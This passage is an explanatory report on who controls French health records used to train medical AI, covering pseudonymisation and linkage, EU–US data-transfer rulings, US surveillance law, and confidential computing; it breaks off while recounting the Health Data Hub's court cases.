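# Data sovereignty and control over health data used to train medical AI

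## How health records become training data, and who can control them

Medical AI systems learn from the records of past patients. A program that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, or one that predicts how long a transplanted kidney will keep working, depends on thousands of earlier cases with known outcomes. Hospitals, insurers and health ministries collected those records for treatment and billing. Using them for research or to train an algorithm is called secondary use.

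In Europe, public bodies hold most of these records, while American companies supply much of the cloud computing that can process them at scale. This has led to a long dispute over data sovereignty, the claim that data should be subject only to the law and decisions of the country or community they come from. Governments, courts, data protection authorities, doctors and campaigners disagree about who may host health records, process them or authorise a given use. Much of the argument concerns the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the handling of information about identifiable people and restricts sending it outside the EU.

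Data sovereignty matters to patients insofar as it makes it less likely that someone will steal their records, misuse them or use them to build a bad model. A measure that reduces one of these risks can leave the others unchanged, so judging it requires knowing where records go and who handles them. France is a useful example because its public bodies publish the procedure.

### From the clinic to the model

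A 58-year-old woman in the Gard, in southern France, might have a screening mammogram at a local hospital and, some weeks later, collect a prescribed medicine from a pharmacy. Different parties would initially hold the records of these two events. *Où sont mes données de santé* (Dauphin, 2026), written for the patients' federation France Assos Santé, explains that doctors keep their own notes under medical secrecy, while the public health insurer keeps the history of reimbursements and gives researchers a version without names or social security numbers.

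The hospital stores the mammogram as a DICOM file, the standard format for medical images. The file can include a patient identifier, and an order number often links it to the radiologist's written report, as *Querying a Clinical Data Warehouse for Combinations of Clinical and Imaging Data* describes. Because this is a screening examination, the regional centre that runs cancer screening also holds a record. According to the Health Data Hub's *Présentation de la base de données DOCS e-SIS* (2025), the centre's database for the Gard and neighbouring Lozère contains each woman's name, date of birth and social security number, the risk factors she declared, four images per examination and, if she develops cancer, its stage and treatment. The Health Data Hub, officially the Plateforme des données de santé, is the French public body that gives researchers access to health data.

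The pharmacy sends its claim to the local health insurance fund. According to the Health Data Hub's *Schémas d’appariement et de circulation des données* (2021), software then applies a hash function to the social security number. The function always turns the same number into the same string of characters, and nobody can simply reverse it. The national health insurance fund, Cnam, hashes the result again and loads the claim into the SNDS, France's national health data system. Hospitals also hash the number before they report a stay. The SNDS takes in about 1.2 billion claim forms, 12 million hospital stays and 500,000 death certificates a year, according to the Plateforme des données de santé's *Session d’information sur les données du SNDS et leurs modalités d’accès* (2026).

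Swapping an identifier for a code in this way is pseudonymisation. ICTRecht's *Pseudonymisation* reproduces the GDPR definition, under which nobody can attribute the data to a person "without the use of additional information", and the organisation must keep that information separate and protected. The woman's code stays the same throughout her life, so a researcher can follow her from pharmacy to hospital ward without learning her name. The constant code also makes her easier to identify. Her row contains her month and year of birth, her commune and the exact dates of her care, and a neighbour who knows those could perhaps pick her out. For that reason, European data protection authorities still treat pseudonymised data as personal data, as SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities* (2025) reports, although courts have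 since had to decide whether that holds for every recipient.

Images take more work to de-identify than claims because a name can appear in the file header or in the picture itself. In *ODIASP*, researchers at Grenoble's university hospital deleted the identifying header fields from their CT scans and discarded derived images such as screenshots. German hospitals in the stroke study *Stroke-CORE* go further with MRI scans by removing facial features on site, because software can rebuild a face from a head scan. A trusted third party manages the codes, while names stay at the hospital that recruited the patient.

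Neither the claims nor the mammogram is much use for training on its own. The claims contain no test results, reasons for consultations or information on smoking, and the mammogram does not show what happened next. When the two are linked, a breast operation some months after a mammogram that two radiologists read as normal points to a cancer they may have missed. Such examples are the most useful for training a model. DEEP.PISTE, a project of the regional screening centre and the company Epiconcept, set out to link these records. When a source holds social security numbers, the procedure is as follows.

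1. The screening centre gives the woman a random temporary code and makes two files. One pairs the code with her social security number, the other with her images and medical details.
2. The file with the social security number goes through a channel that Cnam controls, which turns the number into her SNDS code. The images go to the Health Data Hub.
3. Cnam uses the SNDS code to find her claims, extracts those the project may have and sends them on under the temporary code.
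4. The Health Data Hub joins claims to images, then replaces the temporary code with a project code. The research team sees only the project code.

When a source holds no social security number, analysts match patients on details that both databases share, such as dates and places. For DEEPSARC, a project on rare cancers called sarcomas, software searched the SNDS for the most likely match for each patient in a clinical register, and the team finished matching 19,000 of them, according to the Health Data Hub's *État d'avancement et premières réalisations prometteuses des projets accompagnés* (2024). An attacker trying to re-identify people would use much the same method.

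Projects need permission before any of this work can start. The Health Data Hub checks the application and passes it to CESREES, a committee of about twenty members that assesses the method, ethics and public interest of some 300 projects a year. The CNIL, the French data protection authority, then authorises the project, unless it fits one of the CNIL's standard templates. Finally, a contract with Cnam sets which data the team receives and how long it may keep them.

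The team works on the linked records on Cnam's portal, the Health Data Hub's platform or another system that meets the SNDS security rules. DEEP.PISTE used the Health Data Hub's platform. Under the study's plan, a radiologist would mark the site of the cancer on every mammogram that had tested positive or was linked to a cancer. Training software compares a model's output with such marks and repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters so that the two agree more often. The trained model leaves the platform as a file of numbers with no patient rows in it, though a model can retain traces of its training examples. The DEEP.PISTE study was still under way in January 2024.

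After the model is trained, the hospital still has its images, the screening centre its register and Cnam its claims. A presentation by the Plateforme des données de santé (2026) also lists the Occitanie screening database among those the platform stores already linked to the SNDS, ready for the next project. These copies may have different hosts.

Under the GDPR, each body along this route is either a controller, which decides why and how personal data are used, or a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. Racinoux and Ginestet (2022), in *Cadre général*, give the hospital, represented by its director, as an example of a controller and the company that hosts its health data as an example of a processor. A hospital that rents cloud servers therefore remains responsible for the scans on them. Much of the sovereignty dispute arises because the hospital can instruct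 the cloud company but cannot exempt it from the laws of the company's home country.

### Five things people mean by sovereignty

Data localisation rules require data to stay in a given territory, whoever owns the company storing them. A French decree of March 2026 requires hosts to store health data inside the European Economic Area, according to *Décret n° 2026-209 du 24 mars 2026* (2026), by the legal department of the Paris hospital group AP-HP. People outside the area may still be able to access the data remotely. If an engineer in India logs in to a server in Paris to repair a database, the decree counts this as a transfer to a third country. The transfer is lawful only if the European Commission has found that the country protects data adequately or the host has put other safeguards in place.

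Two US statutes dominate the European debate over data hosting because a US company can own a data centre in Paris. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities order a provider subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever the data are stored. The Act applies to criminal investigations, and investigators normally need a judge's warrant to obtain the content of files. It may also cover European companies that do enough business in the United States.

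Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) allows intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad through US providers, without a separate court order for each target. A special court approves the general procedures once a year. Congress let the section lapse on 12 June 2026, but existing orders stay in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that this gives the agencies until about 17 March 2027, as cited in the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). If Congress has not renewed the section by then, the government will generally need an order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Many members of both parties want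 to renew it, some of them with a warrant requirement that would protect only Americans.

These two laws seem unlikely to be used to seize a nation's health records in bulk. Agencies had 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, and they pick them by identifiers such as phone numbers and email addresses. A table of pseudonymised claims is awkward to search that way, and a criminal warrant concerns a particular case. Europeans worry more that patients have little say and may never learn of an order. The EU Court of Justice has twice struck down transfer arrangements with the United States over access of this kind.

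In France, every commercial host of health data needs HDS certification, which requires hosting in the European Economic Area and documented safeguards against access from outside it. SecNumCloud, the French cybersecurity agency's qualification for cloud services, also requires immunity from non-European law and limits who may own and govern the company. The law firm Delsol Avocats explains the difference in *The Lecornu Circular Of 5 February 2026* (2026). A US company's subsidiary can obtain HDS certification but would struggle to obtain SecNumCloud qualification.

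**Who holds the encryption keys and the software.** If the hospital alone holds the encryption keys, a host ordered to hand over records can supply only scrambled text. This works well for archives and backups but less well for AI, because ordinary training software needs readable records while it runs on machines the host controls. Control also depends on the software, since a platform built around one company's tools is expensive to move. The February 2026 circular by the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, defines digital sovereignty by immunity from foreign law, the ability to replace a component, and French or European control of key technologies. It ranks digital sovereignty second in state purchasing, after operational performance.

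**Who approves each use.** That definition does not cover what researchers do with the data. In France, this depends on CESREES, the CNIL and Cnam, and on a statute that forbids two purposes: marketing health products to doctors or hospitals, and using the data to exclude people from insurance cover or change their premiums. Commercial interest alone does not disqualify a project. Of the 233 projects that the Health Data Hub supported in 2025, 59 involved industry, according to the Plateforme des données de santé's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026). Some state services and public bodies, listed in a decree, have permanent access without going through the project-by-project procedure, and keeping the data on a French-owned server does not limit their access.

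**Who owns the trained model.** In REXETRIS, a project on kidney transplants, researchers linked national transplant and insurance records to improve a score that predicts graft loss. A research unit in Limoges had already patented the original score. The unit intends to give doctors the improved version through its own expert system, which is generous, but the decision belongs to the unit as patent holder. The patients whose records went into the database hold no share in the patent, and French discussions about charging private companies for access have been about paying the organisation that runs the source database.

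### Seven risks to patients

These forms of control bear on different dangers, and some dangers escape most of them.

| Risk | How it could reach a patient | Control that could affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Access by a foreign state | A court or agency abroad orders the host to hand over records | The law that binds the host; keys the host does not hold |
| Theft by criminals | Intruders copy a database to sell it or to extort money | Competent security, fewer copies, encryption; the host's nationality matters little |
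| Misuse by authorised users | A researcher looks up an acquaintance, or a firm pursues a forbidden purpose | Approval of each use, access logs, and a secure processing environment, where users analyse data they cannot take away |
| Re-identification | Someone matches a coded record with facts known from elsewhere | Approval that limits fields and linkages; a secure processing environment |
| Dependence on one supplier | The host raises prices or changes terms, and leaving takes years | Control of the software, and the ability to replace it |
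| Loss of service | A fault, attack or political cut-off stops a system that doctors or researchers need | Backups and a second host; a domestic host helps only against a foreign cut-off |
| Harm from a badly trained model | Software misses disease in people whom the training records hardly cover | Approval that checks who is in the data; wider access to records; a model owner who permits outside tests |

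Attackers can steal health records even if no foreign court can order their disclosure. In 2021 a member of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, raised recent cyberattacks on hospitals and a leak that reportedly concerned about 500,000 patients. Moving such records to a domestic host would make patients safer if that host defends its systems at least as well as the old one did. That depends on the host's engineers and budget, and a certificate of immunity from US law cannot establish it.

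The danger from a badly trained model is the easiest to overlook because it can arise without anyone breaking a rule. Even a large dataset can contain few cancers. The DEEP.PISTE cohort covers 154,981 women and 505,839 examinations between 2004 and 2020. Of those examinations, 27,825 came back positive. Doctors confirmed a cancer in 3,177, and the other 24,648 were false alarms. That gives a model about six confirmed cancers to learn from per thousand examinations, before they are divided by age or breast density. Every woman in the cohort was screened in Gard-Lozère, so a model's performance there is weak evidence of how it would perform in Paris or Marseille, where the women and the machines may differ.

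Such gaps are hard to check for because the SNDS has no information on people's education, occupation or salary, only indirect signs such as a deprivation index for their commune. A developer could test whether a model fails in poor communes, but not whether it fails poor women who live in rich ones.

Strict control can work against patients by limiting the data available to train a model and by delaying access to it. Data from more regions would make a better model, but each added database means another copy, another linkage and more for thieves to steal. By March 2026 the Health Data Hub had loaded 10 of the 22 databases that ministers had chosen for its catalogue, and its staff blamed the SNDS security rules for part of the delay.

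## The court rulings on sending personal data to the United States

Under the GDPR, a hospital in Lyon can send its scans to a company in Boston to train a model only on certain legal grounds. The easiest to use is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough for data to be sent there freely. Where none exists, the hospital can sign standard contractual clauses, which the Commission drafts and both sides must accept unchanged. There are a few exceptions, such as the patient's explicit consent, but they are too narrow for a national research database.

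The Commission has adopted three adequacy decisions based on arrangements with the United States, each covering only American companies that sign up to a set of privacy principles. The EU Court of Justice annulled Safe Harbor in 2015 and its successor, the Privacy Shield, in 2020. The Data Privacy Framework, in force since July 2023, survived its first court challenge in September 2025, and that ruling is now on appeal before the Court of Justice. The cases were mainly about what American intelligence agencies may do with Europeans' data and where Europeans can complain about it, and none concerned health records.

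### Safe Harbor and Schrems I

Under Safe Harbor, which dated from 2000, an American company certified that it followed the scheme's privacy principles, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could take action against it if it did not. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents showing that the agency obtained users' data from large American internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, then complained to the Irish data protection commissioner that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to a country whose agencies could read them. The commissioner declined to investigate because the European Commission had already found American protection adequate. An Irish court asked the Court of Justice whether that finding prevented the commissioner from investigating.

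The Court of Justice ruled on 6 October 2015 that an adequacy decision does not prevent a national authority from examining a complaint about data transfers. The authority must examine the complaint, although only the Court can annul the decision. The Court also held that protection abroad need not copy EU law but must be "essentially equivalent" to it. Safe Harbor fell well short because its principles bound only the companies that had signed up, not the US government, and those companies had to disregard the principles when they conflicted with national security requirements. The Commission had made no findings on how far the US government's access to the data went or what Europeans could do about it.

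The judges also set two limits that courts applied in later cases, both based on rights guaranteed by the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A law that gives authorities general access to the content of people's communications violates the essence of the right to private life. A law that gives people no legal means to see, correct or erase data about themselves violates the essence of the right to effective judicial protection.

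Nash (2025), in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*, describes Safe Harbor as little more than corporate self-certification that did not limit American surveillance powers. Still, the Court's judgment on Safe Harbor criticized the Commission's assessment more than American law, which the Court had not examined statute by statute, so the Commission could hope that a better-reasoned decision would be upheld.

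### The Privacy Shield and Schrems II

The Privacy Shield of 2016 brought more detailed rules for companies and an ombudsperson in the US State Department to take Europeans' complaints about surveillance. Facebook had told the Irish commissioner that it sent much of its data under standard contractual clauses, so Schrems reworked his complaint to challenge those clauses. The case returned to the Court of Justice, which ruled on both the clauses and the Privacy Shield on 16 July 2020.

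This time the Court of Justice examined American law directly. No judge approves individual targets under Section 702, and the court found no clear limits in that law to protect foreigners. Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence gathering, also allows agencies to collect data in transit, for example from cables under the Atlantic, without supervision by a judge. A 2014 presidential directive required agencies to treat foreigners' data with more care, but nobody could enforce it in court. The court concluded that this surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary.

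The ombudsperson did not make up for that. The official reported to the Secretary of State, had no particular protection against dismissal and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders. Europeans therefore had no independent tribunal to turn to, and the court invalidated the Privacy Shield with immediate effect.

The Court upheld the standard contractual clauses, but with a condition that has caused more work than the annulment. Because the clauses do not bind the National Security Agency, the Court required each exporter to check whether the law of the destination lets the recipient comply with them. If it does not, the exporter must add supplementary measures that make up for the problem or stop sending data. A hospital's legal department would therefore have to assess American surveillance law, which the Commission had already misjudged twice.

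### Latombe and the Data Privacy Framework

President Joe Biden responded to the Court's objections with Executive Order 14086 of 7 October 2022, and the Commission then based the Data Privacy Framework on it. The order limits intelligence gathering to what is necessary and proportionate for listed objectives. It allows bulk collection, which gathers data without first selecting a target, only where targeted collection cannot obtain the necessary information.

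It also creates a new complaints procedure. A patient in Lyon who suspects that an American agency has her records can write to the CNIL, which passes the complaint on to Washington. She does not have to prove that her data was collected. A civil liberties officer in the office of the Director of National Intelligence investigates and can order a remedy. She can appeal to the Data Protection Review Court, where three judges from outside the government hear the case and a security-cleared advocate argues for her interests. The court's decision binds the agencies. She receives a standard reply that neither confirms nor denies that she was under surveillance.

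Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament who sits on the board of the CNIL, asked the General Court, the EU's lower court, to annul the framework. He acted as a private individual who uses online platforms that send his data to the United States, according to the court's press release on the website of Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. The General Court dismissed his case, T-553/23, on 3 September 2025.

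Latombe mainly argued that the Data Protection Review Court was a quasi-judicial body dependent on the executive. It sits within the Department of Justice, and the attorney general appoints its judges after consulting the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which is also part of the executive branch. The General Court found the review court independent and impartial because the board must be bipartisan and cannot include serving members of the government, and because the attorney general can dismiss a judge only for cause. Latombe also objected that the attorney general had created the review court by regulation, whereas the Charter requires a tribunal established by law. The General Court held that the strength of the safeguards matters more than the form of the text that contains them.

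Latombe argued that an independent authority should approve bulk collection in advance. The General Court replied that Schrems II doesn't require prior approval and that later review by the Data Protection Review Court is sufficient. It also noted that the surveillance statute, FISA, permits only targeted collection. That is correct, but agencies can still collect in bulk under Executive Order 12333 without any provider's help. The Data Protection Review Court can order an agency to delete the records of the patient in Lyon, but she has to suspect something before she complains, and someone may already have read them.

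His third argument concerned automated decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software alone makes and that affect them significantly, and the United States has no such general rule. The General Court rejected the argument. It reasoned that the GDPR often still binds the company that holds the transferred data, that American laws for particular sectors, including credit, employment, housing and insurance, restrict such decisions and offer redress, and that few cases fall outside both.

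That reasoning applies fairly well to a US insurer's algorithm. It is less relevant to a model trained on European records, because Article 22 covers decisions about individuals, not whether a developer may train a model on their data.

Critics of the judgment make different complaints. On the day of the ruling, the privacy group noyb, which Schrems founded, argued in *EU-US Data Transfers* (2025) that the new deal has almost the same structure as the two illegal ones. Nash puts more weight on the changes to the government's side of the deal and blames a narrow, rushed challenge for the outcome. *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework* (Allioui, 2025) finds the General Court less demanding than the Court of Justice. The General Court drew on the European Court of Human Rights, which gives states some latitude in intelligence matters, and set aside the stricter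 EU rulings on data retention.

Allioui also argues that the phrase "substantially equivalent" sets a weaker test, but this is wrong because the French texts of both Schrems judgments use the same phrase and the English text of *Latombe* uses "essentially equivalent".

According to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, the General Court examined the law and facts only as they stood in July 2023, when the Commission adopted the framework. The judges therefore did not consider anything the Trump administration had done since January 2025. Allioui believes that the Court of Justice has taken later developments into account in previous cases.

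### The appeal

Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The official notice, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), gives his four grounds:

1. The General Court misjudged the law and distorted the evidence when it found that the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges leave its independence intact.
2. It was wrong to ignore the form of the text that created the review court, which in Latombe's view is not a tribunal "previously established by law".
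3. It made three errors on bulk collection. It misread Schrems II as requiring only later review, treated the Court of Justice's two *La Quadrature du Net* rulings on data retention as irrelevant, and drew the wrong lesson from *Big Brother Watch*, a 2021 human rights judgment against the United Kingdom.
4. It contradicted itself by accepting that the US president may secretly update the list of objectives for bulk collection. Latombe relies here on a 2015 human rights judgment against Russia, *Roman Zakharov*.

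The independence ground seems to have the most consequences, because without a tribunal the framework would have the same defect as the Privacy Shield. The fourth ground is narrower, but it raises the problem that nobody outside the US government can check whether surveillance stays within a list that the president may change in secret.

The Court of Justice may never reach these questions. A private person seeking to annul an EU decision must show that it affects them directly, and the General Court skipped that step. Lawyers quoted by the Cross-Border Data Forum note that the Court of Justice must raise this jurisdictional issue even if the parties do not. One of them, Joe Jones, adds that in transfer cases the judges have gone against the advocate general, the adviser whose opinion usually matches the ruling.

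Microsoft has obtained permission to take part on the Commission's side, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США* (2026). Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that Latombe was still waiting for a judgment on 19 November 2026. The framework grew from more than 2,800 American participants in October 2025 to more than 3,700 a year later.

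### Changes in Washington since 2025

The oversight board on which the General Court relied had largely stopped working before the judgment. On 27 January 2025 the White House dismissed its chair and two other members, leaving one part-time member, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington campaign group (EPIC, 2025). Without a quorum, the board probably cannot open new investigations. Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Ed Felten, sued. A district court ordered their reinstatement, but appeal judges suspended the order, and in July 2025 the full appeals court declined to reconsider the suspension (MLex, *US appeals court denies en banc rehearing of stay on PCLOB firings*, 2025).

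The appeals court then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided whether the president could dismiss an FTC commissioner without cause (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he could. The board's case apparently remained open in November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to defend the board's independence.

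*Slaughter* affects the Data Privacy Framework because the FTC enforces the promises companies make under it, and EU law requires independent supervision of data protection. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, the group noyb counts 259 places where the Commission's decision relies on the FTC and calls on the Commission to withdraw the decision. In July the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, also asked the Commission to review the framework.

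Louisa Klingvall, a Commission official, told a conference in November that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side and does not affect standard contractual clauses, which other institutions enforce. She has a point about the FTC, but if the same reasoning lets a president dismiss members of the oversight board at will, it also weakens the safeguard that the General Court cited for the review court. Biden's executive order is equally vulnerable, because any president can revoke it. Schrems told the conference's organisers in August that his lawyers were drafting a new challenge.

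In principle, the lapse of Section 702 will help Europeans once the existing orders expire. But the Congressional Research Service reports that in June the Republican chairs of the Senate intelligence and judiciary committees urged the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Such an order could subject surveillance of Europeans to less judicial oversight than the lapsed law did.

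Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that leading Democrats on the intelligence committees are also pushing to renew the law before the new Congress takes office. By 4 December there was no agreement.

Nobody outside the government can fully assess how the agencies have been using Section 702. The surveillance court's March 2026 ruling, which renewed the programme, is still secret, although the deadline for publishing it passed on 13 September. EPIC sued for its release on 24 November. Rijo (2026) reports in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* that a US senator maintains the court "found major compliance problems". The Court of Justice will probably rule on the data-transfer arrangement without being able to read its most recent official audit.

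### When the records stay in Europe

These rulings concern transfers. Under guidelines that the European Data Protection Board finalised in 2023, a transfer occurs when an organisation subject to the GDPR sends data, or makes them available, to a separate organisation outside the European Economic Area. If the Lyon hospital rents servers near Paris from the French subsidiary of an American company, and nobody outside Europe can log in, no transfer takes place and the Data Privacy Framework does not apply. A ruling on the framework's validity, whichever way it went, would therefore neither make the contract unlawful nor remove the risk that worries the hospital's critics.

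That risk comes from the CLOUD Act, which applies wherever the data are stored. Article 48 of the GDPR, however, recognises a foreign court's order only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, though a company can still argue that another ground in the regulation permits disclosure. A provider that receives an American warrant for files in Paris may therefore have to break one law or the other. If it complies with the warrant, a transfer does take place, and by then the hospital can do little about it.

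The *Schrems* and *Latombe* judgments do not settle whether the mere possibility of such an order makes the host unsuitable. The GDPR leaves the hospital, as controller, to decide whether a processor offers "sufficient guarantees". One view is that a company bound by the CLOUD Act cannot give them, whatever it promises by contract. The opposing view is that the hospital should weigh how likely an order is and which safeguards would protect the data, as with any other security risk. French judges have had to choose between these views in the litigation over Microsoft's hosting of the Health Data Hub.

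The two sides also draw different conclusions from the figures, most of which come from the providers. Since 2020, Amazon Web Services has published how often it gave the US government content that a business or public body had stored outside the United States. It reported no such cases in its reports up to 2024. Microsoft has typically reported at most a few hundred requests per half-year, from all countries combined, for its business cloud customers' data, compared with tens of thousands for consumer accounts. It does not hand over data in every case.

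In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French approval. He replied that he could not, but that it had never happened.

The companies have a stake in these numbers, and the law limits what they may publish. They can report national security orders only in broad ranges and after a delay, and an order often forbids them to tell the customer. These orders can cover stored files. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* notes that Apple lists photos, email and device backups among the content that an order from the surveillance court can require. Company reports also omit any collection that bypasses the provider. Even so, the available evidence suggests that a French patient's file is much more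 likely to reach a stranger through a break-in than through an American warrant.

### Why encryption does not settle it

Encryption protects a stored archive from a foreign order as long as only the hospital holds the key. The European Data Protection Board accepted this arrangement in its recommendations on supplementary measures, which it issued in November 2020 after Schrems II and finalised in June 2021.

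Under the recommendations, an exporter maps its transfers, identifies the legal ground for each, and examines whether law or practice in the destination country undermines that ground. If so, it adds technical, contractual or organisational measures, and it reviews the result regularly. Contractual promises alone will not stop an agency that has legal power over the recipient, so the Board's worked examples rely on technical measures. These include encrypting stored data, splitting data between processors in different countries so that none can reconstruct a record, and sending pseudonymised data while the exporter keeps the key to the codes.

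The pseudonymisation example applies only if the authorities in the destination country cannot identify a person by combining the coded data with other information they may hold. SNDS rows might not meet this condition because they include exact dates of care.

The Board could not think of an effective technical measure, given the technology of the time, for cloud services that need to read the data. Encrypting records in storage and in transit does not help if the provider must process them in readable form and the law of its country gives the authorities more access than a democratic society needs. The final version softened this somewhat by letting an exporter proceed without extra measures if it can document that it has no reason to believe the authorities will apply the problematic law to its data or its recipient. Low numbers of actual requests can support this argument, but they are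 weak evidence because intelligence orders are secret.

Exporters need none of this for transfers to companies in the Data Privacy Framework while the adequacy decision stands. If the Court of Justice annulled the decision because of American surveillance, exporters would have to return to the 2021 checks, and the ruling would make those checks harder to pass. Contractual clauses may be a separate legal instrument, but the recipient would be subject to the same surveillance law. Klingvall's assurance that the clauses are unaffected holds for the dispute about the FTC but would not hold for a ruling about surveillance.

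Training a model clearly falls into the Board's difficult category. A computer stores a mammogram as a grid of brightness values. During training, the software reads a small batch of images from the disk, decrypts them and copies them into the memory of a graphics processor. The processor multiplies the brightness values by the model's parameters, layer after layer, until it has a score for each image. The software then adjusts the parameters and moves to the next batch.

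Ordinary encryption would make the result of the first multiplication useless. It is designed to remove any pattern linking the encrypted numbers to the originals, so a model would learn nothing from them. Training also passes over the data many times. If a team trained on the whole DEEP.PISTE cohort, one pass would involve decrypting about two million images, and ten passes about 20 million.

Even when the hospital keeps the master key, the cloud server usually has the hospital's key system unlock a working key, then holds that key in memory while the job runs. The hospital can cut off future access by refusing further requests, but an operator who controls the server and has an order to copy its memory can still take the images during training.

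Homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted data, would avoid the problem. But it usually makes computation at least thousands of times slower, which is too slow to train a large image model from scratch.

### Confidential computing and its limits

Cloud companies have responded with confidential computing, which is meant to let a processor read the records without giving access to the company that owns it. Recent server chips from Intel and AMD can run a customer's virtual machine in memory that the chip encrypts with a key that never leaves it. The cloud operator's software can start or stop the machine but can read its memory only in encrypted form. Nvidia added a similar mode to its graphics processors with the H100 generation, so that training can be protected too. The slowdown is usually modest because the chips compute on unencrypted data internally.

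The hospital still needs to verify that it is connected to a protected machine and not an imitation. The chip allows this through remote attestation, in which it computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret that the manufacturer built in. The hospital's key system releases the key to the mammograms only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches that of the training program the hospital approved. If the operator substitutes a modified program that copies images elsewhere, the fingerprint changes and the key system in Lyon does not release the key.

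Confidential computing addresses much of the Board's objection, because an ordinary administrator at the host could no longer read the records and would have nothing useful to hand over. However, the Board's 2021 examples do not include it, and whether the Board accepts it would depend on how far a hospital can trust the chip.

Confidential computing is weakest against someone with physical access to the servers, which the operator has. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than 1,000 dollars between processor and memory and extracted the secrets that Intel and AMD chips use for attestation. Someone with those secrets can make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one, and the hospital's key system would then release the key. Intel and AMD do not promise protection against physical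 attacks of this kind. An outsider would have trouble reaching a server in a guarded data centre, but a host acting under a court order would already have access.

The hospital also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which signs its certificates and supplies updates to its internal software. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies. Moving the same chips to a French data centre would remove the American cloud operator but not the dependence on an American manufacturer. The CLOUD Act provides for warrants for one customer's files, not for orders that a chip maker subvert its own product, which would be far more drastic.

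## France's Health Data Hub in court, 2020 to 2026

The EU rulings on transfers did not settle whether a public body may keep health records on European servers run by an American company's subsidiary. The question came before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, because the Health Data Hub has rented its computing from Microsoft since it opened in 2020. In October 2020 and again in March 2026, the judges accepted that American authorities might obtain the data but let the work continue.

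### An AI research platform on Microsoft's cloud

Laurent Vilboeuf, then the Hub's interim director, told a parliamentary inquiry under oath in March 2026 that the Hub originated in a 2019 report on AI and health data. In that report, two members of parliament, Cédric Villani and Gérard Longuet, found that researchers struggled to get hold of the data (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 6*, 2026). A law of 24 July 2019 created the Hub to make access easier. According to the law firm Hunton, the government also hoped it would help doctors study rare diseases and use AI to improve diagnoses. The Hub was to store copies of many databases, including the main SNDS database, and let researchers link and analyse them in closed workspaces with as much computing power as a project needed.

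The government picked the supplier before parliament passed the law. It very discreetly chose Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in early 2019, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors. The health ministry's statistics department paid the first bills. The Hub then signed its own contract with Microsoft's Irish subsidiary on 15 April 2020, during the first Covid lockdown.

There was no competitive tender for hosting the data. The official reason was that only Microsoft had the technical capacity, as the member of parliament Juvin recalls in *Hébergement des données de santé*, a written question to the health minister in October 2023. Anticor, an anti-corruption association, reported the matter to the national financial prosecutor in March 2021, alleging favouritism.

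Outsiders cannot easily check the official reason. Hela Ghariani, the Hub's director since April 2026, told the same inquiry that the Hub had reviewed the market in 2019, 2020 and 2022, with a further study in 2023, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 33* (2026). She said that some functions, such as the management of access rights and encryption keys, had since appeared or improved in the offers. Nexedi, a French software company, maintains that European solutions existed all along and that the Hub never answered the firms offering them. Philippe Latombe, the inquiry's chairman, suggested that French providers had not faced quite the same questions as American ones. Vilboeuf, who arrived long afterwards, could not say whether this was so. Latombe is hardly neutral, having asked the EU courts to annul the Data Privacy Framework. Still, once engineers have built a platform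 around one company's functions, other companies' offers will tend to look incomplete.

Azure cost about 10.5 million euros before tax between 2019 and February 2026. Consultants, mostly from the French firm Capgemini, cost roughly another 10 million. Vilboeuf could not tell the inquiry whether Capgemini had helped choose Microsoft, because he had seen no documents from before 2020.

### The emergency order of October 2020

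The Hub began work early because of the pandemic. A ministerial order of April 2020 let it collect pharmacy records, laboratory results, emergency calls and other data for research on Covid. Opponents challenged this before the Conseil d'État. On 19 June a judge rejected most of their case but asked for more guarantees on how the Hub concealed patients' identities, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. A month later the EU Court of Justice annulled the Privacy Shield in Schrems II, which strengthened the opponents' argument, and they returned to court on 28 September.

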